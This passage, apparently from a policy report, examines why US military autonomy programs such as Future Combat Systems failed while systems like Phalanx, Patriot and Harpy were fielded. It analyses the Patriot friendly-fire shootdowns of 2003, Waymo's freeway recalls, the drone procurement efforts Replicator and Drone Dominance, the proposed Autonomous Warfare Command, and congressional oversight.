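The panel found causes familiar from FCS: requirements written without regard to cost, immature technology, optimistic budgets and skipped prototypes. It distrusted the Army's official explanations, which it found too general and sometimes contrary to what its members knew from their own work on the programs. A former chief executive told the panel, "We have not learned any new ways to go wrong." The Army agreed to implement 63 of the panel's recommendations (Lopez, 2011, *Army to implement 63 Decker-Wagner acquisition recommendations*).

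Programs could therefore fail without autonomy, though autonomy may still have raised the risk. The panel cited the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, as a model of restraint. Its three essential requirements were to hit the target, work, and cost less than $30,000. Several autonomous systems that reached the field had similarly narrow jobs.

### Defenses against incoming missiles

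In 1980, the US Navy began equipping its ships with Phalanx, a 20-millimeter rotary cannon with its own radar, as a last defense against missiles. In automatic mode, it searches for objects, identifies threats by their speed and path, and fires at them. It also tracks its own bullets to correct its aim. The crew decides when to turn on automatic mode and can make the gun hold fire.

A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers the last 1.5 kilometers in five seconds, which leaves almost no time for a person to approve each shot. Phalanx is an autonomous weapon system, and it has been in service for more than four decades.

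The Phalanx has also hit a friendly ship and a friendly aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on an American frigate fired at radar-reflecting strips that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy, and some rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

Patriot, an Army missile system first fielded in 1984, defends a much larger area, where friendly aircraft also fly. Its radar and software detect and classify objects. An operator must authorize each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Crews need automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through every step.

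Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there is more traffic and objects are harder to identify. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on air defense for more than 35 years, argues that the Army never fully understood this difference.

### Robots, radar hunters and drones

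The thousands of bomb-disposal robots that American forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan had almost no autonomy. An operator steered the robot by camera and used its arm to inspect a suspected bomb or place an explosive charge beside it. The robot only had to travel a short distance at low speed. Losing one was far better than losing a technician, and operators knew at once when a robot had failed. The small FCS robot had a similar design and also worked best when a soldier steered it.

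Israel Aerospace Industries developed Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, to destroy air defense radars. Before launch, people choose the search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. Harpy then flies there, circles, and dives at the source of a matching signal without further approval. It had more freedom to choose targets than any robot the Army described for FCS, yet it entered service before FCS began.

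Harpy's task of recognizing a radar is much easier than finding a tank under trees, because a radar has to transmit to work and its signal helps identify it. But the signal does not reveal who is standing next to the radar, and the crew may escape by switching the radar off. There is little public evidence about Harpy's accuracy in combat, and its export sales are evidence only that armies wanted it.

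In Ukraine, many attack drones now have terminal guidance, software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and marks it. The software then tracks the target in the video and steers toward it, even if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link. At 25 meters per second, the last 500 meters take 20 seconds, so the software steers alone only briefly. It can lose the target in smoke or switch to a similar vehicle that passes in front.

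These drones are cheap enough for units to lose many of them, and a second drone can often film the result within minutes. But drone autonomy still requires significant pilot involvement, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which draws on interviews with Ukrainian forces, American officials and drone companies.

### Comparing the fielded and cancelled systems

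The first five systems below reached the field, and the last four did not.

| System | Breadth of function | Variety of environment | Dependence on a network | Tolerance of losses | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Narrow: stop incoming missiles | Low: air close to the ship | Low: has its own radar | Low: protects a whole ship | Fast in tests; little combat use |
| Patriot | Moderate: stop missiles and aircraft | Moderate: crowded airspace | Moderate: can fire alone, but sees less | Low | Slow: few engagements |
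| Bomb-disposal robots | Narrow: inspect and destroy bombs | Moderate: streets and roadsides | Low: one short link | High | Immediate |
| Harpy | Narrow: attack radars | Low: looks only for signals | None after launch | Complete: used once | Slow and uncertain |
| Ukrainian terminal guidance | Narrow: follow a marked target | High, but only for seconds | Low at the end of the flight | Complete: used once | Often minutes |
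| FCS brigade | Very broad: most of what a brigade does | High: any land, any kind of war | Almost total | Low: crews relied on it | Very slow: full test planned years after the start |
| Aquila drone | Broad: scouting, artillery, laser guidance | High: day and night, under attack | High: constant video link | Low: few, costly aircraft | Slow: eight years to the user test |
| Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems | Broad: surveillance, strike, jamming | High: defended airspace | Moderate | Low | Slow: ended before its fly-off |
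| Robotic Combat Vehicle | Moderate: scout and guard | High: open country | High: soldiers steered it | Low at almost $3 million each | Moderate: soldiers tried prototypes |

FCS is the extreme case. According to RAND, the Army was developing new doctrine for the brigade at the same time as its equipment, so it could not judge the machines against a settled way of fighting.

The number of jobs a system had and the variety of its environments best distinguish the fielded systems from the programs that collapsed. Fielded systems had fewer jobs, worked in simpler surroundings, or used their autonomy for only a few seconds. Being expendable matters less than the success of cheap drones might suggest, since navies kept Phalanx and armies kept Patriot, neither of which is expendable. Fast feedback helps developers improve a weapon, but Harpy reached the field without much of it.

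Nine systems are too few to prove any of this, and the ratings are judgments made with the outcomes already known. SADARM and BAT are counterexamples, since the Army cancelled both even though each had a narrow job and needed no network once released. Urgency may also explain some of the pattern. Navies had few other ways to stop a missile in its last seconds of flight, and bomb technicians in Iraq needed help immediately, whereas the Army already had tanks when it planned FCS.

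### How Patriot killed three airmen

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on March 23, local time. As it began to descend, the display at a Patriot battery marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic challenge. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

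A British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
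- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, which all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.
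- The rules for self-defense were too weak to protect a misidentified aircraft, and the procedures for returning flights took no account of where the batteries were.

A working identification system would have prevented the shot. A short delay probably would have too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed its rules and fired in "perceived self-defense," according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The rules need to change if a crew can follow them and still kill two allies.

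Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode. On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told a command center, which made the same mistake, and then a second battery did too. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the center ordered two launches.

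In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false missile track, and the jet was not initially mistaken for a missile. The director at the command center ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready," intending only for them to prepare. In automatic mode, that order made the first available launcher fire. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

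Hawley's account explains more than Central Command's summary, which left unclear how trained operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile. In both accounts, agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each battery has a 1 percent chance of reporting a false missile and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. That rises to once in 100 if the same interference fools both.

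The Defense Science Board also pointed to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. Patriot mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, or about once per 20,000 sorties. But Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements, so 18 percent of them were against friendly aircraft. When real targets are this rare, mistakes can make up a large share of engagements even if the error rate is very low.

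The Army had received warnings. In 1984 its own guidance was not to use automatic mode, and in 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on it. Hawley blames the Army's confidence after the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board noted that the main identification system had also performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### What changed after the Patriot deaths

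After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, and no more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was not tested. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017.

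The Army added checks before a launch and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In Britain, the head of Strike Command recommended testing each aircraft's identification system after takeoff and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

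Responsibility was also hard to assign. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered that unfair, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

The Defense Science Board called for more human control, but human control also has limits. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense operators, examines the Patriot cases alongside the shootdowns of an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Malaysian one in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020. In the 1988 case, equipment on the American cruiser that shot down the airliner correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. People can misread correct data, and they are poor at watching a screen for hours and then reacting within a minute. Hawley still favors automatic fire against a mass missile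 attack, which could overwhelm human operators.

### Driverless cars as a benchmark

Driving software has improved a lot since the Army cancelled FCS, and Waymo's robotaxis are the best-measured example. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, found that they had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

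In its own analysis of 271 million miles, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the independent study also found a large improvement.

Waymo's cars had a weakness in freeway construction zones that these averages do not show. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them the following May, after several cars drove into closed sections. In June it recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, according to the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) gives two causes: the cars sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much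 priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause is a bad choice between two dangers, not a failure of perception like the first.

Waymo began returning to freeways in July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. On November 11, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that state officials had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of repeated construction-zone incidents. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that another Waymo car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

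Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it suspended freeway rides nationwide. Those rides had been available in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Earlier recalls concerned flooded roads and stopped school buses, according to *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges).

A car can therefore be much safer than a human driver on average and still handle an unusual scene badly. Waymo also has advantages that an army would lack in war. It owns all its cars, chooses where they drive, and can take them off a type of road when something goes wrong. Its cars don't face an enemy who tries to trap them, for example by building a false construction zone.

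Military vehicles also have to drive off-road. The Army's convoy software was still stopping for speed bumps in 2024, so progress on city streets did not automatically transfer to military vehicles. DARPA's later off-road program is better evidence that the gap is closing.

### What better AI solves, and what it leaves

Better perception would have removed some of the obstacles that FCS faced. Software can now recognize vehicles and people in video while running on a computer small enough for a cheap drone. A robot that can perceive its surroundings needs less attention from its operator and puts less load on the network. But better software would not have made the FCS vehicles lighter or their armor stronger, and the radios would still have been late.

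Software can solve only part of the jamming problem. A drone can navigate by camera when satellite signals fail, and terminal guidance can finish an attack without a link. But a drone that has lost contact cannot receive an order to stop or learn that friendly troops have moved into the area. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado also lacked information that others had, even without jamming.

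A better camera can't always show which side a vehicle belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, including captured ones, so software could identify a tank's model correctly and still attack the wrong side. Crews need markings, radio identification or reliable reports of where their own forces are, and any of these can fail or fall into enemy hands.

An enemy can also respond to better recognition software by using more decoys. Suppose the software attacks 95 percent of the real tanks it sees and half of the decoys, and the enemy sets out four decoys for every tank. About 68 percent of attacks will then hit decoys. If better software attacks only 10 percent of the decoys, that share falls to 30 percent. But the enemy can raise it back to 68 percent by setting out 20 decoys per tank, which may be affordable if they are made of wood or inflatable fabric. The better software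 is still useful because it forces the enemy to spend more on decoys.

Test data may be the hardest thing to get. Waymo's cars drove their 271 million miles on the streets where they operate, while Patriot had only 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion. Armies can collect many recordings of friendly aircraft in peacetime, which would help with errors like the Tornado shootdown. They have far fewer recordings of an enemy's newest missiles and decoys, which the enemy has good reason to hide until a war.

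Steckler expects a major war to remove many of the bureaucratic obstacles to military AI, but not the difficulty of making new systems work together at scale. Steckler also warns that a war may not leave forces enough time to develop the new doctrine, training and supply arrangements they would need to use autonomous drones well.

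## Whether buying cheap drones quickly avoids the old failures

In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks promised that the Pentagon would field thousands of affordable drones within two years and learn to buy such weapons faster. Her initiative, Replicator, was close to the opposite of Future Combat Systems (FCS). The Pentagon would separately buy machines that companies were already making, and expect to lose many of them. The Pentagon has since tried to extend this approach to far larger purchases, and in September 2026 it proposed a new military command for autonomous warfare.

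### What Replicator delivered

Hicks wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The drones were to be "attritable," or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). With firepower spread over many drones, an enemy would no longer have a few valuable targets to hit. The enemy might also have to fire interceptors that cost more than the drones they destroyed.

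The Pentagon had delivered only hundreds of Replicator drones by the August 2025 deadline. It classifies the exact number, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the Congressional Research Service relied on one former official for its estimate. But the estimate is probably sound, because several current and former officials suggested the same to DefenseScoop (2025), and the program's defenders use it too. T.S. Allen, who ran Replicator's first phase until a few months before the deadline, said the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract, according to *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025).

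Replicator promised to field drones, and putting them on contract does not fulfill that promise. Still, hundreds of drones in two years was fast for the Pentagon, and supporters told The Washington Times that Replicator's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys. Critics had reason to distrust the official optimism. Responsible Statecraft notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that the initiative had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands of drones.

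Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy when Steckler interviewed them for the Carnegie Endowment's August 2026 study. Hicks had used the services' existing budgets to avoid creating a new bureaucracy. But this let the services insist on their usual contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the drones. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its warhead.

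Price alone limited how many drones Replicator could buy. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million to the program in fiscal 2023 and obtained another $200 million for 2024. The full $500 million would have bought 5,000 Switchblades at about $100,000 each, with nothing left for software, boats or other drones. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. By January 2025, many officials working on the program outside the Pentagon already thought it was too small, according to *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025).

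### The request for $54.6 billion

The Trump administration folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which it set up in 2025. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested about 240 times as much money for the group as it had received the year before:

| Step | Money for the group |
|---|---|
| Funding in fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Request for 2027, ordinary budget | $1 billion |
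| Request for 2027, through reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| Senate appropriators' addition to the ordinary budget | $3 billion |

Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said reconciliation suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology because it would give the department more freedom over when to spend the money. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said DAWG would not choose one design and buy it forever. That would avoid one of the FCS program's worst mistakes, which was committing production money to a design before anyone had tested it.

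But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion would also cover operations, training and upkeep. These costs recur every year, so one-time money is a poor way to pay for them.

The request was also risky because it depended on Congress passing another reconciliation bill for defense. Senate appropriators were already doubtful about such a bill in June 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). In November, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to pass one (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

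As an alternative, the appropriators' bill adds $3 billion for the group to the ordinary budget and spreads it across the services, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That is about 6 percent of what the Pentagon wanted through reconciliation. Congress had not settled the final appropriations as of late November.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money doesn't give companies the steady demand they need to invest. The committee also found that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation money, the government had committed only half of it to contracts and other obligations. The Pentagon might therefore have struggled to spend $53.6 billion quickly even if Congress had provided it.

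Without adjusting for inflation, $54.6 billion is about a third of what the Army expected to spend on all of FCS. Buying many kinds of drone in small batches limits the damage from any one mistake. But a department that spends that much in a year or two has less time to learn from the first batches before it pays for the rest.

### How the Drone Dominance competitions work

A separate program, Drone Dominance, spreads its purchases over several rounds. In each round, called a Gauntlet, companies bring small attack drones to an Army base, and military operators fly them. The Pentagon publishes a ranking and orders drones from the best performers. Other companies can improve their designs and try again about six months later.

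The first Gauntlet, held at Fort Benning in Georgia in early 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. In the second, at Fort Carson in Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon ranked the drones separately for long-distance strikes and close-quarters fighting. It plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the nine companies that made the top five in either ranking.

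The program aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027, so the first two rounds account for less than half of the goal. The Pentagon scheduled an extra round for "bomber" drones in October and plans two more full rounds. Steckler puts the contracts on offer at over $1 billion, or roughly $5,000 per drone.

These drones probably have little autonomy. A Ukrainian design called the Shrike 10 Fiber won the first round with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up, on criteria that included ease of use and speed of production. It trails a fiber-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands. This makes it hard to jam, so it has less need for software that can finish an attack without the pilot.

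Small drones also have little room for computers and batteries. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition software for small onboard computers performs about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. Software that coordinates a swarm is immature and needs at least one pilot. Steckler expects the military may end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

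A little autonomy can still be worth buying. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. If a $5,000 drone reaches its target 15 percent of the time, each arrival costs about $33,000. If adding the module raises that rate to 75 percent, each arrival costs about $7,000. The drones' precision remains low, though, so a drone that reaches its target may still miss it.

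### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler's study groups the obstacles to military AI into eight bottlenecks. The examples below come from the study and the budget record. The last column gives a separate judgment on whether buying cheap drones quickly helps.

| Bottleneck | Example | Effect of buying cheap drones quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the best recognition software | Helps if a simpler drone will do |
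| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as aids to helicopters for a decade | Little direct effect |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the Switchblade purchase | Helps if one office controls the money |
| Political obstacles | Most of the 2027 request depended on a one-time bill | Adds a need for steady annual funding |
| Industrial challenges | American drones still use Chinese motors and batteries | Makes shortages worse |
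| Testing and evaluation | The Switchblade was unprepared for jamming in Ukraine | Helps for simple drones with a pilot |
| Integration | Replicator came with no new doctrine | Leaves more work to the units |
| Oversight constraints | People have to approve attacks | None |

### Readiness and cost

The new approach helps most with the FCS readiness problem, because a Gauntlet needs only a few good entrants, whereas FCS needed nearly all of its critical technologies at once. If each of 23 drones independently has a 50 percent chance of being good enough, at least five will qualify 99.9 percent of the time.

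The chances are not fully independent, because different drones can rely on the same parts. Many models on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. If China stopped exporting one of those parts, several winners could stop production at the same time.

The LUCAS attack drone shows how fast a simple purchase can go. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, copied the design from Iran's Shahed drone and won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later. The Shahed had already been used heavily in Ukraine and the Middle East, so the concept was much less risky than that of an untried brigade. It is unclear how many drones the company can make.

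Supporters have a good argument for drones cheap enough to lose in combat. American forces lost dozens of MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones, in the 2026 war with Iran. The Air Force now wants to replace the Reaper sooner, with large numbers of a cheaper drone, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026).

Drones are harder to make cheaply with American parts. One manufacturer told Steckler's source that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive," which sounds like an exaggeration for a whole drone. But wages alone make a large difference, since a typical American manufacturing worker earns about ten times as much as a Ukrainian one. In July 2026, the Pentagon official in charge of building up the American industry said it was still in its earliest and hardest phase and made only a fraction of Ukraine's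 output (Reuters, *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output*, 2026). Meanwhile, the government was tightening its rules on American-made parts.

The Army is trying to increase supply by turning depots that once made tank parts and artillery shells into drone factories (Judson, 2025, *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part*). It hopes to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years.

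A large stock of drones also needs regular replacement. Suppose the Pentagon reaches 200,000 drones at $5,000 each, and new jamming methods or aging batteries make each one useless after two years. It would have to buy 100,000 a year, for $500 million, to keep the stock the same size. If a service bought the first 200,000 with one-time money, without a yearly budget for replacements, it could be left with only obsolete drones.

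### Getting different drones to work together

A soldier can fly one attack drone without connecting it to any others, so Drone Dominance avoids much of the integration work that delayed FCS. That work becomes necessary when a commander wants drones from several companies to search an area together. If every pair of companies needs its own connection, engineers have to build and maintain 36 connections for nine companies, and each software update can break some of them. A common standard would reduce the number to nine, but someone has to write and enforce it.

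The Pentagon recognizes that different drones need to work together. It hired seven companies to supply software for Replicator's autonomy and command systems, and Hurst said the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was testing tools to coordinate different drones. But in 2025 the Pentagon abolished its slow process for setting requirements across the services. Steckler warns that companies may now be unsure what to build, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force may buy drones that cannot fight together.

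Even drones that never exchange data can interfere with each other. They share radio frequencies and airspace with helicopters, artillery and friendly jammers. Human controllers now manage much of this traffic using fixed procedures that Steckler considers unsuitable for a battlefield full of drones.

### Testing before buying

Drone Dominance lets military operators fly the drones before the Pentagon places large orders, which is a major improvement on the FCS schedule.

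The second Gauntlet also had a useful number of flights, averaging about 81 sorties per model, compared with six missile firings in the FCS user test of 2010. By the rule of three, 81 sorties without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about 4 percent. That evidence is good enough for an expendable drone with a pilot, but far too weak to show that software choosing its own targets rarely attacks the wrong ones.

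Companies improved their drones between rounds. In the first round, 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometers. In the second, all 11 models that flew the long-distance trials reached 15 kilometers. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the second round had a separate contest for close-range drones. Still, FCS engineers never had a chance to improve a complete brigade between tests.

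A competition between individual drones is a poor guide to how a unit will perform with hundreds of them. The Army extrapolated in a similar way when it studied the FCS network with 30 nodes and planned for more than 5,000. The Pentagon could add a round in which a whole battalion flies drones from several makers at once, against an opponent that jams them. Such trials matter more now that the Pentagon has cut the staff of its independent test office.

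Ukrainian forces accept less testing because they can abandon a bad drone cheaply. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Abandoning a bad drone is harder for an army that buys its stock in peacetime and discovers the fault on the first day of a war.

### Pilots, supplies and permission to fire

Drones bought quickly still need trained people to use them. The Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps offers courses of 2 to 15 days. Ukrainian soldiers told interviewers that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. More autonomy could eventually reduce this training, but for now the cheapest drones may need the most skill to fly.

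Units also have to store, charge and move the drones. Steckler notes that every additional model makes this harder because it brings its own parts and batteries. Buying from nine companies protects the Pentagon against one bad supplier, but it may leave a battalion with several sets of spares to manage, a burden that the price of a drone doesn't reflect.

The Army's Shadow drone shows how a purchase can fail after delivery. In the 2010s the Army paired Shadows with Apache attack helicopters, although the Shadow took longer to launch and could not fly in the same winds and rain. Some units deployed without their Shadows. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, says the Army kept the program until 2025 partly because it promoted officers who reported success. Buying cheap drones will not fix this unless junior officers can report that a drone is useless without harming their careers.

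The need for approval to fire also limits how many attacks drones can make. Pilots of armed aircraft reported waiting about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A commander who handles requests one at a time could approve 12 attacks an hour if each took five minutes, but only one if each took an hour, however many drones were available. To approve attacks faster, the military could add commanders, loosen its rules or let software make more of the decisions. Large stocks of drones will increase the pressure to choose the last two.

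### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Uncrewed aircraft such as the X-47B flew well, but no service committed to buying them. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that could give such machines a permanent owner. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would have "service-like authorities," meaning some of the powers the Army or Navy has over its own forces. Each service would also set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

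A memorandum of November 30 sets the timetable, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Consult Congress about purchasing and service-like powers |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
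| October 1, 2027 | Begin initial operation |

The career paths may matter more than the headquarters, because they could give drones the committed officers that the X-47B lacked.

The command needs legislation. It has some support in Congress, where the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill had already proposed a command for robot warfare in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). But *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate existing powers instead, according to the memorandum. That could get the command started, but a later secretary could take those powers back, and delegation would not provide new money.

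The Senate appropriators' plan to spread the drone money across the services, so that all of them keep adapting to drones, could also weaken the command. Replicator's officials blamed much of its shortfall on money that came through the services. A commander of any rank who depends on four services' budgets could have the same trouble.

Supporters can point to results from a smaller reorganization. In July 2026, Hegseth put uncrewed systems under a single manager (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). By November, the Pentagon said this office had delivered more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East during the year, at a cost of about $782 million (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026). The delivery was large by any earlier standard, but more than 24,000 of the systems were defenses against drones and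 only about 1,300 were attack drones, so it is weaker evidence that the Pentagon can field attack drones in huge numbers.

Central control also has a mixed record. The F-35 fighter has had one joint office since 2001, yet Steckler notes that the program has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. Infantry brigades had valued the Shadow drone for reconnaissance, while aviation units considered it a burden. A new command could repeat that mistake if it moves drones away from the troops who find them useful.

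### The uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force is taking a middle course with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two models are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. The Air Force plans to have 500 of them by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

These aircraft can carry much better sensors and computers than a small attack drone, and Steckler thinks the hardware for capable autonomy at this size is probably close. Fighter squadrons are an obvious user because the aircraft help them instead of replacing them, much as the Navy's MQ-25 tanker does. But a squadron can't discard and replace a faulty jet as easily as a small drone, so the Air Force has to find more of the faults before delivery. It also has to make the wingmen work with crewed fighters, so it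 still faces more of the testing and integration problems that Drone Dominance avoids.

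## Who checks a military AI system before it is used in the United States

Congress scrutinized Future Combat Systems (FCS) more closely than most weapon programs. It required GAO to audit the program every year and ordered the Pentagon to hold a formal review in 2009 to decide whether FCS should continue. Few of the drones and software updates the military now buys are large enough to attract such scrutiny.

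### The go/no-go review of FCS

GAO proposed the review in 2006, and Congress wrote it into law the same year. The Secretary of Defense had to hold it within 120 days of the program's preliminary design review and answer three questions:

- Did the Army have a valid need, and was FCS the best way to meet it?
- Could the Army develop and build FCS with existing resources?
- Should the program continue, change or end?

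In 2008 GAO asked for measurable criteria, and Congress expanded its list of criteria from six to ten. One required the secretary to determine whether "actual demonstrations, rather than simulations" had shown that the concept would work. Congress was right to require this, because the Army wanted crews to rely on information instead of armor. GAO reported in March 2009 that nobody had attempted anything close to a demonstration of that idea, or would before the review.

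The Pentagon's own criteria were easier to meet. In August 2008 its acquisition chief told the Army what to bring to the review in five areas, including the network and the uncrewed systems. The testing criteria called for early prototypes and the completion of certain events, such as a joint experiment, but none required evidence that the whole concept worked.

Gates announced the end of the crewed vehicles on April 6, 2009, a month before the design review was due, so the review did not decide the matter. A different secretary could have kept the program going, because Congress had demanded findings without specifying what would happen if they were bad.

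The audits still had some influence. Two of GAO's proposals became law. By March 2009 the acquisition chief had also concluded that Boeing's fixed fee was too high and that Boeing could earn most of its incentive fees before showing that the systems worked together. A few weeks later, Gates cited the fee structure as one of his reasons.

GAO could advise Congress but could not stop FCS. On March 12, 2009, it suggested that Congress hold back some of the next year's money until the review was complete, and all production money for the main systems until prototypes had worked with the network. Gates moved to end the program 25 days later. The years of public criticism probably made the cancellation easier to defend, but the program had already run for almost six years, and ending it still took a secretary willing to do so.

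### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, so the defense secretary can change it without approval from Congress. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, explains the revised version in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

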